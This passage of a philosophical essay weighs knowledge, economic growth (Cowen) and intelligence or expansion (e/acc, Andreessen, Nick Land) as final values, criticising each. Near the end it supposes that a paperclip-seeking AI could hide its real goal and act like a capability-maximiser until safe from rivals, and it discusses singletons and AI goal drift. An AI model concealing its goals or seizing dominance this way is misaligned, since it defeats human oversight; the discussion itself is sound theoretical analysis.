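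Whether this matters depends on whose knowledge counts. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel described a view on which a fundamental advance in mathematics or astronomy is important even if very few people understand it and it has no practical effect. He wrote that many people think "the mere existence of such understanding somewhere in the species" is worth substantial sacrifices. On this view, once one person has proved a theorem, humanity has proved it, and a second proof adds nothing, so a civilization that had found all the main truths could hardly improve its stock of knowledge.

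In his third lecture, Hurka treats Nagel's view as an optional addition that need not carry great weight. He thinks the main perfectionist concern is that everyone should live a good life. Children are born knowing no physics, so each generation can gain all of it anew, however long ago it was discovered. Hurka therefore thinks schools should teach physics and biology partly because understanding the world makes pupils' lives better. A civilization that discovered nothing new but taught everyone well could contain far more knowledge, counted person by person, than one with brilliant researchers and an ignorant public. Valuing knowledge in this way is compatible with an end to discovery, and may even be a reason to move some researchers into teaching.

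### Knutzen's unfinished business

A defender of continued inquiry might appeal to its history as well as to the knowledge it yields. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it includes long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete. He considered this a personal preference, but Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that other people should accept.

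Most arguments that human extinction would be bad appeal to the happy lives that would never be lived. Some philosophers reject these arguments because they doubt that adding happy people makes the world better. Knutzen has some sympathy with the usual argument but looks for a reason that doesn't depend on it. He finds one in projects that have a goal and that people have already begun. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic comprehension of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, so it can be worth continuing but cannot be completed. He calls the value of keeping something going *perpetuation-value* and the value of moving towards a worthwhile goal *progress-value*.

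A project's goal has to be independently worthwhile, because there is no reason to complete a worthless project. Knutzen calls understanding nature an intrinsic good, so his argument builds on a claim like Ross's.

He adds that progress can make humanity's future more meaningful without making anybody better off. He imagines that people in the future will be equally well off whether or not they find a unified theory of physical forces, and judges that finding it would still be meaningful. He also compares a long future with little cultural progress to a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

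Knutzen raises an objection to his own view. Suppose people formed a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but no one would ever see it and taking part did nothing for them. The chain would be pointless, and perhaps a pattern of scientific progress that benefits nobody is pointless too. He replies that science, unlike the lights, pursues a real good, and people can share in the achievement and find meaning in it. This reply is fair for a project that people care about, but weaker for one that continued after everybody had lost interest. Knutzen allows that a collective project may be meaningful only if enough of those involved find it so.

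The argument supports finishing science but not endless inquiry. Knutzen says that progress-value is bounded and implies an end point. If humanity completed all its valuable projects, this reason to continue would lapse, although there could be others. He allows that new projects may join the list, but a reason to finish existing projects isn't a reason to start new ones, just as a duty to keep promises isn't a reason to make them.

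Perhaps science can never be complete, because nature or human intelligence sets a limit. Suppose that each century researchers work out half of what remains. They will always have something left to do, but after ten centuries it will be less than a thousandth of the original task. If the reason to continue shrinks with the task, it will never disappear but may become too weak to justify much expense.

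If a machine finished the theory and people came to understand it, humanity would comprehend nature, as Knutzen hopes. But he compares humanity's projects to a relay race that lasts for generations and that the whole team wins, and it isn't clear that the team has won if a machine runs the last leg.

### From one final value to the first

None of these arguments shows that knowledge should come before other goods. Suppose the value of a world is *P* + *wK*, where *K* is the understanding in it, *P* is the value of everything else and *w* is the weight of understanding. Ross's comparison keeps *P* the same in both worlds, so at most it shows that *w* is greater than zero. The world with more understanding would be better for any positive *w*, however small.

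Ross ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure, and suggested that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. For Hurka, too, knowledge is one good among several. He assumes that a state should only encourage people to pursue knowledge, and not, for example, imprison adults who fail an examination in general knowledge, because people may have a right to choose their own course of life and because fear of punishment could replace the love of knowledge. He adds that other responsibilities will often outweigh even public support for the arts. Knutzen does not settle how much weight progress should have, and accepts that welfare might almost always outweigh it. He says that feeding everyone may be more important than sending another probe into space, although he thinks only the probe offers a reason to keep the human story going.

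Nagel comes closest to a ranking in his remark about substantial sacrifices, but he is reporting what many people think and doesn't say what they should be willing to give up. One might put knowledge first because people need it to solve every other problem, as the physicist David Deutsch does in defending open-ended inquiry. That would make knowledge the most important means to other ends, and anyone who argued this way would have to account for knowledge that is dangerous to have.

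To show that knowledge matters more than other ends, Ross would have needed a different pair of worlds, in which the people in one understood more but also suffered more than those in the other. The society that had to choose between a telescope and pain relief for its dying faces that kind of choice, and one can doubt that the world with more understanding is better.

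## Economic growth: Cowen's case for putting it first

A society that cannot afford both a telescope and pain relief for its dying could try to become rich enough to pay for both, instead of arguing about which matters more. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, recommends roughly this in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). In *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), a summary of the book, he writes that a society should hold stubbornly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. In his view, governments should seek the fastest growth they can sustain without violating anyone's rights.

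### Wealth Plus

Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. GDP includes a restaurant meal but leaves out the same meal cooked at home. Cowen wants to maximise a broader quantity, *Wealth Plus*, which also counts leisure, household work and environmental amenities such as clean air. Cowen (2020) points out in *Why economic growth should be a priority for policymakers* that a fourteen-hour working day might raise measured GDP for a while, but it would take away people's leisure and eventually exhaust them.

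He thinks the two measures usually move together, and cites a study that found a correlation of up to 0.98 across countries between GDP and a broader measure of welfare. That figure mostly reflects the enormous gaps between rich and poor countries. It is much less useful for choosing between two policies in the same country, where GDP might rise a little while leisure falls.

### Compounding

If income grows at a yearly rate *g*, after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level. In a century, it multiplies by about 2.7 at 1 per cent growth and by about 7.2 at 2 per cent. If two economies start with the same income and grow at these rates, the faster one is only about 1 per cent richer after one year, but almost 2.7 times as rich after a hundred years.

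Cowen's main historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1990. If it had grown one percentage point less each year, he writes, it would have been no richer than Mexico by 1990. Over 120 years, losing a percentage point divides final income by about 3.3, whether the actual growth rate was 1.5 or 2 per cent. The comparison therefore holds if Americans in 1990 were about 3.3 times as rich as Mexicans. Cowen cites only his own earlier work for this, and the ratio depends on whether one converts pesos at the exchange rate or by what they could buy in Mexico. If Americans were four times as rich, the slower-growing United States would still have been about a fifth richer than Mexico. But its income would have been less than a third of what it actually was, which is enough to support Cowen's argument.

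In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Cowen tells Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that everyone would now be extremely poor if growth over the past thousand years had been a percentage point lower. This longer comparison fails because growth averaged well below 1 per cent a year over that period, so subtracting a percentage point would have meant a shrinking economy. Growth of 1 per cent a year for a thousand years would have multiplied incomes by about 21,000, far more than they rose. Sustained compound growth is recent, and Cowen's argument works only if it can continue.

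### Counting people who are not yet born

Most of the benefits of faster growth go to people in the future. Economists often *discount* these benefits, counting them for less the later they come. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) accepts discounting for money, because a dollar invested today can yield more than a dollar next year. He rejects it for well-being because nobody can invest well-being. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one benefit today outweighs 131 equal benefits a century from now, or more than 39 billion five hundred years from now.

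He also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return millions of years from now, having hardly aged. It would be absurd to give them too little fuel to land safely just because the landing is so far in the future. Cowen doesn't insist on a discount rate of exactly zero, as long as the chance of a much better future carries decisive weight.

The economist Robin Hanson replies, in his Overcoming Bias post *Stubborn Attachments*, that most people act as if they cared little about the distant future, and that their preferences can be consistent. That is true, but consistent preferences can still be mistaken, and Cowen is arguing about what people should care about.

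### Rights and stability

Cowen puts rights before growth. He says torturing and killing babies would be wrong even if it raised long-run growth, and he thinks anyone can see this without a theory. But he told Wiblin that rights are "just a kind of placeholder" in the book, and he doesn't specify which ones people have.

In his review, Hanson lists measures that might make people plan further ahead, from abolishing taxes on bequests to electing presidents for life and letting people sell themselves into slavery, and asks which of them Cowen would accept. Cowen answered that he had already endorsed much of the list, though he thought the evidence was against presidents for life. Slavery presumably violates a right, and laxer safety tests for medicines might too. Without a list of rights, nobody can tell how much growth those rights would rule out.

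Cowen uses "stability" mainly to mean a low risk that civilization will collapse, not that it stays the same size. He thinks growth usually lowers this risk, since poor societies have repeatedly fallen to famine, drought and conquest, while rich ones can pay for armies and protection against asteroids. He also thinks a society could not safely choose a simple life, because a richer tyrant would conquer it.

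Wiblin asked whether people in the 1930s and 1940s should have welcomed rapid growth in Stalin's Soviet Union, which later acquired nuclear weapons. Cowen said that on balance the growth was a huge benefit, because it helped the Soviets stop the Nazis. But the same growth also added to the later risk from Soviet nuclear weapons.

### The argument in steps

Cowen's case runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and people disagree about how to weigh the gains against the losses.
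2. Some comparisons avoid this difficulty. If one society is several times as rich as another, life there is better for virtually everyone, by nearly every standard that people hold.
3. Over several generations, a small but lasting increase in the growth rate produces a difference of that size.
4. The well-being of future people counts about as much as that of people alive now.
5. A lasting increase in growth is therefore more important than almost anything else a policy could achieve, provided that civilization survives.
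6. Governments should maximise sustainable growth within the limits set by rights.

The argument depends most on the second step. Cowen expects a hedonist, an art lover and a champion of personal freedom to prefer Denmark to Burkina Faso, and Denmark today to Denmark in 1930, even if they disagree about what is good. The richer society has better medicine, more art and more ways to live, so wealth is a convergent means. Cowen uses this convergence to settle a dispute about what a society should do, while Bostrom used convergence to predict what intelligent agents would do.

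Suppose society A has 100 units of output and 20 units of leisure per person, while society B has 90 and 24. If a unit of leisure is worth *p* units of output, Wealth Plus is 100 + 20*p* in A and 90 + 24*p* in B. B has more whenever *p* is above 2.5, so people who value leisure differently may disagree about which society is ahead. Now suppose society C has 700 units of output but only 10 of leisure. Its Wealth Plus is 700 + 10*p*, which is higher than A's unless *p* is above 60. Few people value leisure that much, so most would agree that C is ahead of A.

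Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* objects that people will never agree on what Wealth Plus contains. It cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method meeting certain reasonable conditions can always turn individual preferences into a consistent social ranking. This is a good objection to using Wealth Plus to choose between A and B, but a weaker one to choosing C over A, because there is no conflict to resolve when everyone has the same preference.

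Hanson complains that Wealth Plus can be expanded to include any good that a critic says growth would damage. If so, more Wealth Plus is better by definition, and Cowen needs separate evidence that faster-growing economies produce more of it. A richer society may also do worse by some values. Cowen concedes that growth may not be good for animals, given the spread of human settlement and the cruelty of factory farming, and that he has no method for weighing their claims against those of people.

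### First in practice, but still a means

Current Affairs' *Stubborn Detachment* (2019) accuses Cowen of subordinating nearly all other moral values to the maximisation of GDP. This criticism omits both the rights and the broader measure, and it confuses a practical priority with a final value. Cowen says truth, beauty and justice can matter apart from happiness, and he wants growth because it supports them. He thinks people who value many things have more reason than utilitarians to want wealth beyond a comfortable level, since extra income may add only modestly to happiness but still bring more discovery and creativity.

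When Wiblin suggested that perfect drugs might make life ten times better, Cowen replied that a world devoted only to pleasure might be a dystopia. On his view, growth that led to such a world could be a failure. He resembles the physician more than the astronomer, although he wants more from technology than cures and comfort. He would have no reason to want growth if it no longer brought any of these goods.

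In day-to-day politics the distinction may be hard to see. Cowen thinks governments should follow a rule of promoting growth and not keep making exceptions, because each exception leaves people in the distant future much worse off. A finance minister who followed this advice might act much like one who thought growth was the highest good.

### Objections at Cato Unbound

In January 2019, the online magazine Cato Unbound published Cowen's summary alongside responses from the philosopher Agnes Callard, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College, and Eli Dourado, an entrepreneur who had worked at the Mercatus Center.

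Kim accepted the mathematics of compounding but asked what Cowen would give up for growth. Kim would trade some growth for better community colleges and a minimum wage of $15 an hour. He also asked why policy should make his grandchildren richer still when they will already be much richer than he is. In *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen (2019) replied that wise spending on education also raises growth. He later added that income inequality across the world had been falling for decades, and that he didn't mind if growth created billionaires faster as long as it helped the poor.

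These replies leave Kim's question about his grandchildren unanswered. Someone who refuses to discount future well-being can still hold that a dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, and Cowen allows for this in his 2007 article. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, roughly as a study he cites found, an extra dollar is worth only a seventh as much to someone with seven times the income. At 2 per cent growth, people become seven times as rich in about a century. To do more good then, a dollar taken from an average person today would have to grow to more than seven dollars, which requires a return of more than 2 per cent a year. A dollar taken from a poor person would have to earn more.

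Callard found Cowen's conclusions too ordinary for such radical premises. In Cato Unbound's *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (2019), she observes that he mostly tells people to carry on as they are, although counting everyone who will ever live equally might be expected to require enormous sacrifices. She reads this as an answer to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give away most of what they have to distant people in need. Cowen can reply that money invested in a growing economy may help even more people later. Cowen protested that he was more radical than Callard realised, since he wants rich countries to spend much less on the elderly and more on the young.

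Callard then attacked Cowen's argument for that proposal, which compares people with houses. Nobody should spend a million dollars repairing a house that would cost half a million to rebuild, and Cowen suggests that replaceability should count for something with lives too, though he doubts that replacement cost is the right measure. Callard answered that one house can replace another but a new child cannot replace a dead one. In Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019), Cowen replied that if lives are not comparable, nobody can rank societies, and if they are, growth is decisive in ranking them.

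Callard rejected the dilemma with an example from her teaching. She reads each student's outline but not their drafts because she has decided that this is what she owes each of them, without comparing the worth of their minds. A state could decide in the same way how much medical care it owes each person. Her example shows that people can ration help without ranking lives, but not how large the ration should be. She also noted that the promise of care in old age might encourage people to take risks that benefit the economy, so cutting that care might not raise growth.

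Her other objection, in Cato Unbound's *Utilitarianism as an Esoteric Doctrine* (2019), is that Socrates, Vermeer and Newton contributed greatly to growth without being especially interested in it. If growth depends on people who pursue truth, art or religion, those who believe in putting growth first might do best to keep that belief to themselves. Cowen agrees that other motives may produce better results, though he questions how much Vermeer did for the economy. A government could then pursue growth even if most of its citizens had other goals.

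Dourado came closest to admiring growth for itself, but even his admiration depended on where growth leads. In Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth Isn't Just Ethical, It's Sublime* (2019), he describes growth as the latest in a series of leaps that includes the origin of life, language and farming, and hopes that faster growth will let him see more of the story before he dies. Callard asked whether he therefore wanted growth to end so that something better could follow. He answered, in Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth… and What Comes After* (2019), that growth would still matter, as farming does now, but that it is beautiful because it drives the world towards the next phase.

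Dourado also asked how much risk Cowen would accept. He imagined an action equally likely to triple the world's wealth or destroy civilization, so that expected wealth would rise by 50 per cent. Cowen said that he doesn't maximise expected value and gives special weight to extinction. He would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy even with a 51 per cent chance of winning. Each round would raise the expected total by 2 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten rounds is only about 1 in 840. Cowen admitted that he had no general solution for conflicts between growth and safety, though he thought better institutions would usually serve both.

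### If growth ends or its benefits fade

Cowen thinks the weakest point of his book is that progress may be only temporary. Suppose a policy raises one generation's income, and half of the gain disappears with each generation after that. All later generations together then gain only as much as the first did, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Fading benefits reduce the total just as a discount rate would, so the future gains are no longer vast even without discounting.

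Cowen told Wiblin that even with a 37 per cent chance of decline and a 63 per cent chance of progress, progress would dominate the expected value. This is in tension with his refusal to gamble the galaxy on expected value, although he says his arguments apply best to outcomes within current growth trajectories. Hanson thinks a policy devoted to a tiny chance of endless growth would almost certainly look like a huge mistake later.

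Growth might also stop because an economy reaches a ceiling, physical or otherwise. If the ceiling were 100 times today's income, growth of 2 per cent would reach it in about 233 years and growth of 1 per cent in about 463. People living before the later date would gain a great deal from the faster rate, but everyone born afterwards would have the same income either way. If civilization lasted ten thousand years, more than 95 per cent of that time would fall after the later date. Survival would then matter more than the rate of growth, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that faster progress might bring humanity's end closer.

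Cowen does not expect an endless future. He guesses that about ten billion people will live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He also sees at least a 10 per cent chance that civilization will collapse into a much poorer and more violent state within a thousand years. He accepts that if the end is likely to come soon, the case for maximising growth no longer holds and people are left with "a kind of brute deontology", which means following moral duties without appeal to a long future.

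However, Cowen would have little to regret if growth ended at a high level that people could sustain, as long as they still had the health, art and freedom he wants growth to bring.

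## Expansion and intelligence as nature's own ends: effective accelerationism and Nick Land

Cowen could accept a rich civilization that had stopped growing, but the philosopher Max More would have thought it had given up. More helped to found the Extropy Institute, which brought together programmers, scientists and libertarians who hoped to live indefinitely and settle space. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defines *extropy* as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Under its first principle, Perpetual Progress, Extropians seek more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, overcome whatever limits them, and expand into the universe, "advancing without end".

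Max More revised the wording of this principle several times. In the 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, he called it Boundless Expansion and listed "personal power" among its aims. A later version, in The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, ends with "Growing in healthy directions without bound". Requiring growth to be healthy means judging which growth is worth having by some standard other than growth itself.

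More also denies that Extropians pursue technological advance for its own sake, and he doesn't offer his principles as universal values. He sees technology as a means of improving people, which has no final stage because a probing mind can always imagine a better self. This view is close to perfectionism, and it leaves open whether he values the level people reach or the process of improving, since someone who wants the best possible self will keep improving anyway if the best is always out of reach.

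### The argument from thermodynamics

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* says that an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has worried a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI). In a conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), Jezos recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. According to Studio Dirt, Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

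Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes e/acc as a continuation of earlier discussions on the Extropian mailing lists. Verdon named his computer hardware company Extropic. But the Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the Extropians as devoted to fighting entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, whereas the founders of e/acc think life flourishes by producing more of it.

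Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Living things take in free energy, energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy. They claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this. Life makes copies of itself because more copies consume more free energy, and intelligence helps it find new supplies. In their view, firms and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to whatever helps civilization maintain itself and grow. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. They also argue that people need no special loyalty to biological life, since minds will have to take other forms to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is.

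Jezos and bayeslord argue that markets should be left free to experiment. They cite a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, according to which average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. If half of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, the average is two. In the next generation, the type that leaves three makes up three-quarters of the population, and the average is 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two. The theorem is sound, but it concerns numbers of offspring, and it assumes that a failed variant removes only itself from the population. If a thousand laboratories each ran a different experiment with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival would be about 37 per cent.

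### What England's physics shows

The physicist Jeremy England, whose work Jezos and bayeslord rely on, derived a lower limit on the heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. In "Statistical physics of self-replication" (2013) he showed that

*q*/*T* + *s* ≥ *k* ln(*g*/*δ*),

where *q* is the heat released per copy, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, *s* is the change in entropy inside the system and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The rate of copying is *g*, and *δ* is the rate at which copies spontaneously turn back into their raw materials. For something that copies itself once an hour, and whose copies would revert once in a million hours, the right-hand side is about 13.8*k*. Copying twice as fast raises it only to about 14.5*k*.

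This is a minimum, and the formula does not imply that a replicator benefits from exceeding it. A bacterium gains nothing by giving off far more heat than it must, and one that wastes less may have enough food left to make another copy.

The word "exponentially" has a basis in a theorem by the chemist Gavin Crooks, but his theorem compares a process with the same process run backwards. A process that produces entropy Δ*S* is roughly exp(Δ*S*/*k*) times as likely as its exact reversal. That is why a dropped glass shatters and the pieces never reassemble. The theorem does not predict whether the glass will fall off the shelf.

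England's later work on *dissipative adaptation* does compare different outcomes. When an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, the matter can drift into arrangements that it reaches by absorbing and dissipating a lot of work, because it cannot easily retrace those steps. But the likelihood of an arrangement also depends on its energy and on how easily the matter can reach it. England's results make it less surprising that lifelike order arises without a designer, but they don't establish that the future with the most dissipation is the most likely, let alone that it will contain a great civilization.

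Dissipation is also a poor measure of life. Fresh asphalt reflects about 5 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it and a broadleaf forest about 15 per cent, and both turn nearly all the rest into heat. Paving over the forest would, if anything, increase the rate at which the Earth turns sunlight into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord don't want that. They write at the start of their *Notes* that life converts free energy into entropy, and by the end that civilizations convert it into "utility", but they never explain how they got from entropy to utility.

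### From a tendency to a value

Even if the physics did favour larger and smarter civilizations, that would only mean they were more probable. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger things. The doctor's biology may be correct, but it gives nobody a reason to let her die.

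Moore had made a similar complaint in *Principia Ethica* about Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, who Moore thought inferred "better" from "more evolved". T. H. Huxley, Darwin's longtime defender, argued in an 1893 lecture that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it. Huxley's position is no easier to derive from biology than Spencer's, because people can agree entirely about what nature tends to do and still disagree about whether to help it.

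A defender might reply that human beings are part of the process and cannot opt out of it. Katsafanas argued the same way about action, and the argument fails here too, because an aim can be inescapable without being worthwhile. Every possible policy dissipates energy, so the fact that a policy does so is no reason to prefer it to the others.

Jezos and bayeslord could make a better argument. They want the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread, and they could argue that conscious life is good, that more of it is better, and that expansion is the way to get more. They would then need no premise about the will of the universe, and thermodynamics could at most help people predict which policies will succeed. But growth would then be a means to consciousness, and the case for it would depend on whether the minds that win the competition will be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say there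 is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this beyond the proposal that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, which many philosophers and neuroscientists would dispute. If they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could end in something like the planet of self-improving factories where nobody lives.

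### Why an inevitable process needs supporters

According to Studio Dirt, an e/acc manifesto treats markets and technology as guaranteed to evolve beyond human comprehension. If this evolution is guaranteed, it is puzzling that the movement needs supporters. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler raised the same problem with Marxists in the 1890s. They had founded parties to bring about socialism even though they thought it was inevitable, which he compared to founding a party to bring about a lunar eclipse.

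Marx's answer, of sorts, was that people can shorten the birth pangs of a new society even if they cannot prevent the birth. Accelerationists can likewise say that an inevitable outcome could still come sooner or later. They would still have to explain why sooner is better, and inevitability doesn't show that it is.

Another possible answer is that growth is certain overall but nobody knows who will take part in it, so a society that regulates heavily will lose to one that doesn't. This may be true, and it could give a government good reason to avoid falling behind. But it is advice about how to survive a competition, and it would apply equally to one that everyone had reason to regret.

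Jezos and bayeslord write as if the outcome were still open. They warn that trying to hold civilization in a static equilibrium is likely to end in catastrophe, and that regulation slows progress. If opponents can do that much damage, the "will of the universe" is a forecast that people can prevent from coming true, and they need some other reason for deciding whether to do so.

### Andreessen's manifesto

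The American investor Marc Andreessen avoids most of these difficulties because he doesn't use the thermodynamic argument. Fortune (2023) called his best-known essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), an effective-accelerationist manifesto, and parts of it fit that description. He writes that societies, like sharks, grow or die, and that people should put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". But he also quotes Deutsch's view that the future is not predetermined, which gives his readers a reason to act.

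Most of Andreessen's reasons for valuing growth concern what it brings. He believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", including cures, higher wages, cheaper goods and a larger population. He uses Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine" for the union of markets and technology, and says that it works for human beings. Someone who values growth for these reasons should want it to stop if it ceased to serve people. Andreessen doesn't expect that to happen, because he thinks human wants are infinite.

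Andreessen wants everyone to reach the level of energy use in developed countries, and then to use a thousand times more. Americans use energy at an average rate of nearly 10 kilowatts each, so 8 billion people using a thousand times that would need about 80,000 terawatts, around two-thirds as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Almost all of it would end up as heat. He wants to rely on nuclear power, which would add this heat to what the Sun already supplies, so most of the increase would have to happen away from the Earth's surface.

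Another strand of the manifesto comes closer to valuing struggle for its own sake. Andreessen names Nietzsche's Last Man, a contented creature who has "discovered happiness" and wants nothing more, as an enemy, and he praises ambition, aggression and conquest. He paraphrases a line by the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti about beauty existing only in struggle. The two strands are compatible while there are diseases to cure and power stations to build, but they conflict if technology succeeds. If all goods became as cheap as pencils, as Andreessen hopes, much of the resistance he admires people for overcoming would be gone, and he doesn't say whether he would then prefer to keep the abundance or the struggle.

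### Land's argument from evolution

Nick Land reaches a more extreme conclusion from a different starting point. His 2013 post "Monkey Business" takes up the complaint that capitalism turns the pursuit of resources from a means into an end. Most people who make this complaint want the economy to serve human purposes again, but Land welcomes the pursuit of resources as an end in itself. *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), by the blogger Malcolm Pollack, lays out the dispute and quotes the central passages of another of Land's posts, "Against Orthogonality".

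The title refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals. Land's reasoning, put in order, is this:

1. Even people who accept the orthogonality thesis admit that advanced agents will share the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and the acquisition of resources.
2. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, every final value began as a means that outgrew its original use.
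3. Nobody who takes science seriously can look outside nature for other purposes.
4. Omohundro's drives are therefore the only real purposes there are.
5. Greater intelligence serves all of them, so intelligence that works to improve itself is the end in which the others meet.

Much of the second step is true. People who liked sweet things once got more calories than people who didn't, and their descendants like sweetness enough to buy sweeteners with no calories. Parental love, curiosity and the wish to be admired probably have similar histories.

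But these examples count against the fourth step. A mother wants her child to be happy, not copies of her genes to spread, and she may love an adopted child just as much. Her love began as a means to reproduction and became a separate aim, as the word "hypertrophy" implies. If overgrown means are real ends, then so are love, music, mathematics and many others. If they are only means that no longer serve their original purpose, the same is true of the drive for intelligence. Land needs a reason to count that drive as a real end and dismiss the rest, and the history of evolution doesn't provide one.

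Pollack grants that the second step is plausible but calls the third a statement of faith, since Land cannot know that nothing outside nature gives people purposes. Pollack himself thinks only God could do so. He also points out that Land's conclusion wouldn't follow even if Land were right about nature. In a universe without purposes, people could adopt any goals they liked, including the health and happiness of human societies. Pollack can't see why anyone in that position would choose to maximise intelligence and leave humanity behind.

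### The pill that changes its taker

In a post called "Will-to-Think", Land makes a further argument that doesn't depend on where values came from. He adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then kill them. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, since only someone who had taken it could think the changes through. Land asks whether we trust anything more than intelligence to tell us what is right. Anyone who says yes has to reason their way to that answer, and so relies on the intelligence they claim to trust less.

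Gandhi has more choices than this suggests. He could look for a milder pill, take it in small doses and reconsider after each, or spend some years thinking about which changes in his values would be corrections and which would be damage. He could also use reason to decide to limit his reasoning without contradicting himself. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic after careful thought has reasoned that she will be better off unable to think for two hours.

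Trusting intelligence as a guide is also different from wanting it as an end. A walker in fog may trust her compass more than anything else she carries, but she wants to get home. Land gets from trusting intelligence to wanting it by arguing that since a superior mind would help us achieve whatever we want, we really want the superior mind itself. The same reasoning would prove that a shopper really wants money, because she needs it to buy whatever she wants.

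In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, once close to Land's circle, charges that Land has made his position immune to reasons. The charge has some force here, because Land treats an objection to the will to think as a refusal to think, and when argument fails he asks who is going to win.

### What it costs to keep a simple goal

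Some of Land's defenders now concede that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible, and deny only that competition would produce one. They argue that an agent that wants paperclips must keep reinterpreting its goal as its understanding of the world changes. "Paperclip" is a rough human category for bits of bent wire, and an agent that comes to think in terms of quantum fields must work out again and again what falls under it. A rival that simply wanted more capability would not have to do this work and would eventually outgrow it. They also think a mind that transforms everything else it touches is unlikely to leave its own goal unchanged, and they point to human beings, whose urge to look into the next valley grew into mapping the microwave radiation left over from the early universe.

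Even a small proportional drain on resources would matter in a long enough race. If the two agents start equal, and the rival grows by 10 per cent in each round while the paperclip agent grows by 9 per cent, the rival is about a thousand times as large after 760 rounds. But it is doubtful that the drain is proportional, since working out what counts as a paperclip needn't take more resources as an agent acquires more matter. If it always takes one unit, that is a tenth of the resources of an agent that has ten, and a millionth of the resources of one that has a million.

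The paperclip agent can also wait. If making paperclips early would slow its growth, it has reason to make none until it is safe from rivals, and to behave until then just like an agent that wants capability for its own sake. Competition selects agents by what they do, so it cannot easily separate two that behave alike. An agent that wanted to maximise intelligence would have translation problems too, because "intelligence" is at least as vague as "paperclip", and the agent would have to keep deciding what the word meant as its theories of the mind changed.

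Selection does not always favor intelligence either, and bacteria have thrived without brains. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and using that much energy on a brain benefits only animals that live in certain ways.

### Between orthogonality and convergence

Bostrom's thesis was about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Land and his defenders mainly make a claim about which combinations will last, so both could be right. Jessica Taylor, an American researcher who used to work on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence and goals as independent. In her view, which she calls *obliqueness*, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve as it gets smarter and values that stay the same, because some of what it values depends on how it understands the world.

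A missionary whose one aim is to save souls can't keep that aim unchanged if she becomes convinced that there are no souls. She might turn to relieving suffering, or to keeping her community together, or decide that nothing matters. Her new belief rules out some of her options but doesn't determine which of the others she takes, and a cleverer missionary would face the same choice. On a view like Taylor's, intelligence pushes minds to revise their values but doesn't lead them all to the same ones. This seems the most believable of the three positions, but it makes forecasting harder, because it doesn't imply that an AI's first goals will last or that anyone can foresee what will replace them.

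Land's prediction also requires that selection never stop. Selection works on things that vary, pass on their differences and succeed to different degrees. Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton that copied itself accurately and permitted no rivals could end selection by removing the variation. Land's defenders answer that it would always have to think hard to detect rebels, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. That is true, but it would only need to be more intelligent than its likely opponents, which doesn't require its intelligence to grow forever. Unless it met competitors from elsewhere in space, it could settle at a sufficient level of intelligence and use the rest of its resources for other goals, such as making paperclips or music.

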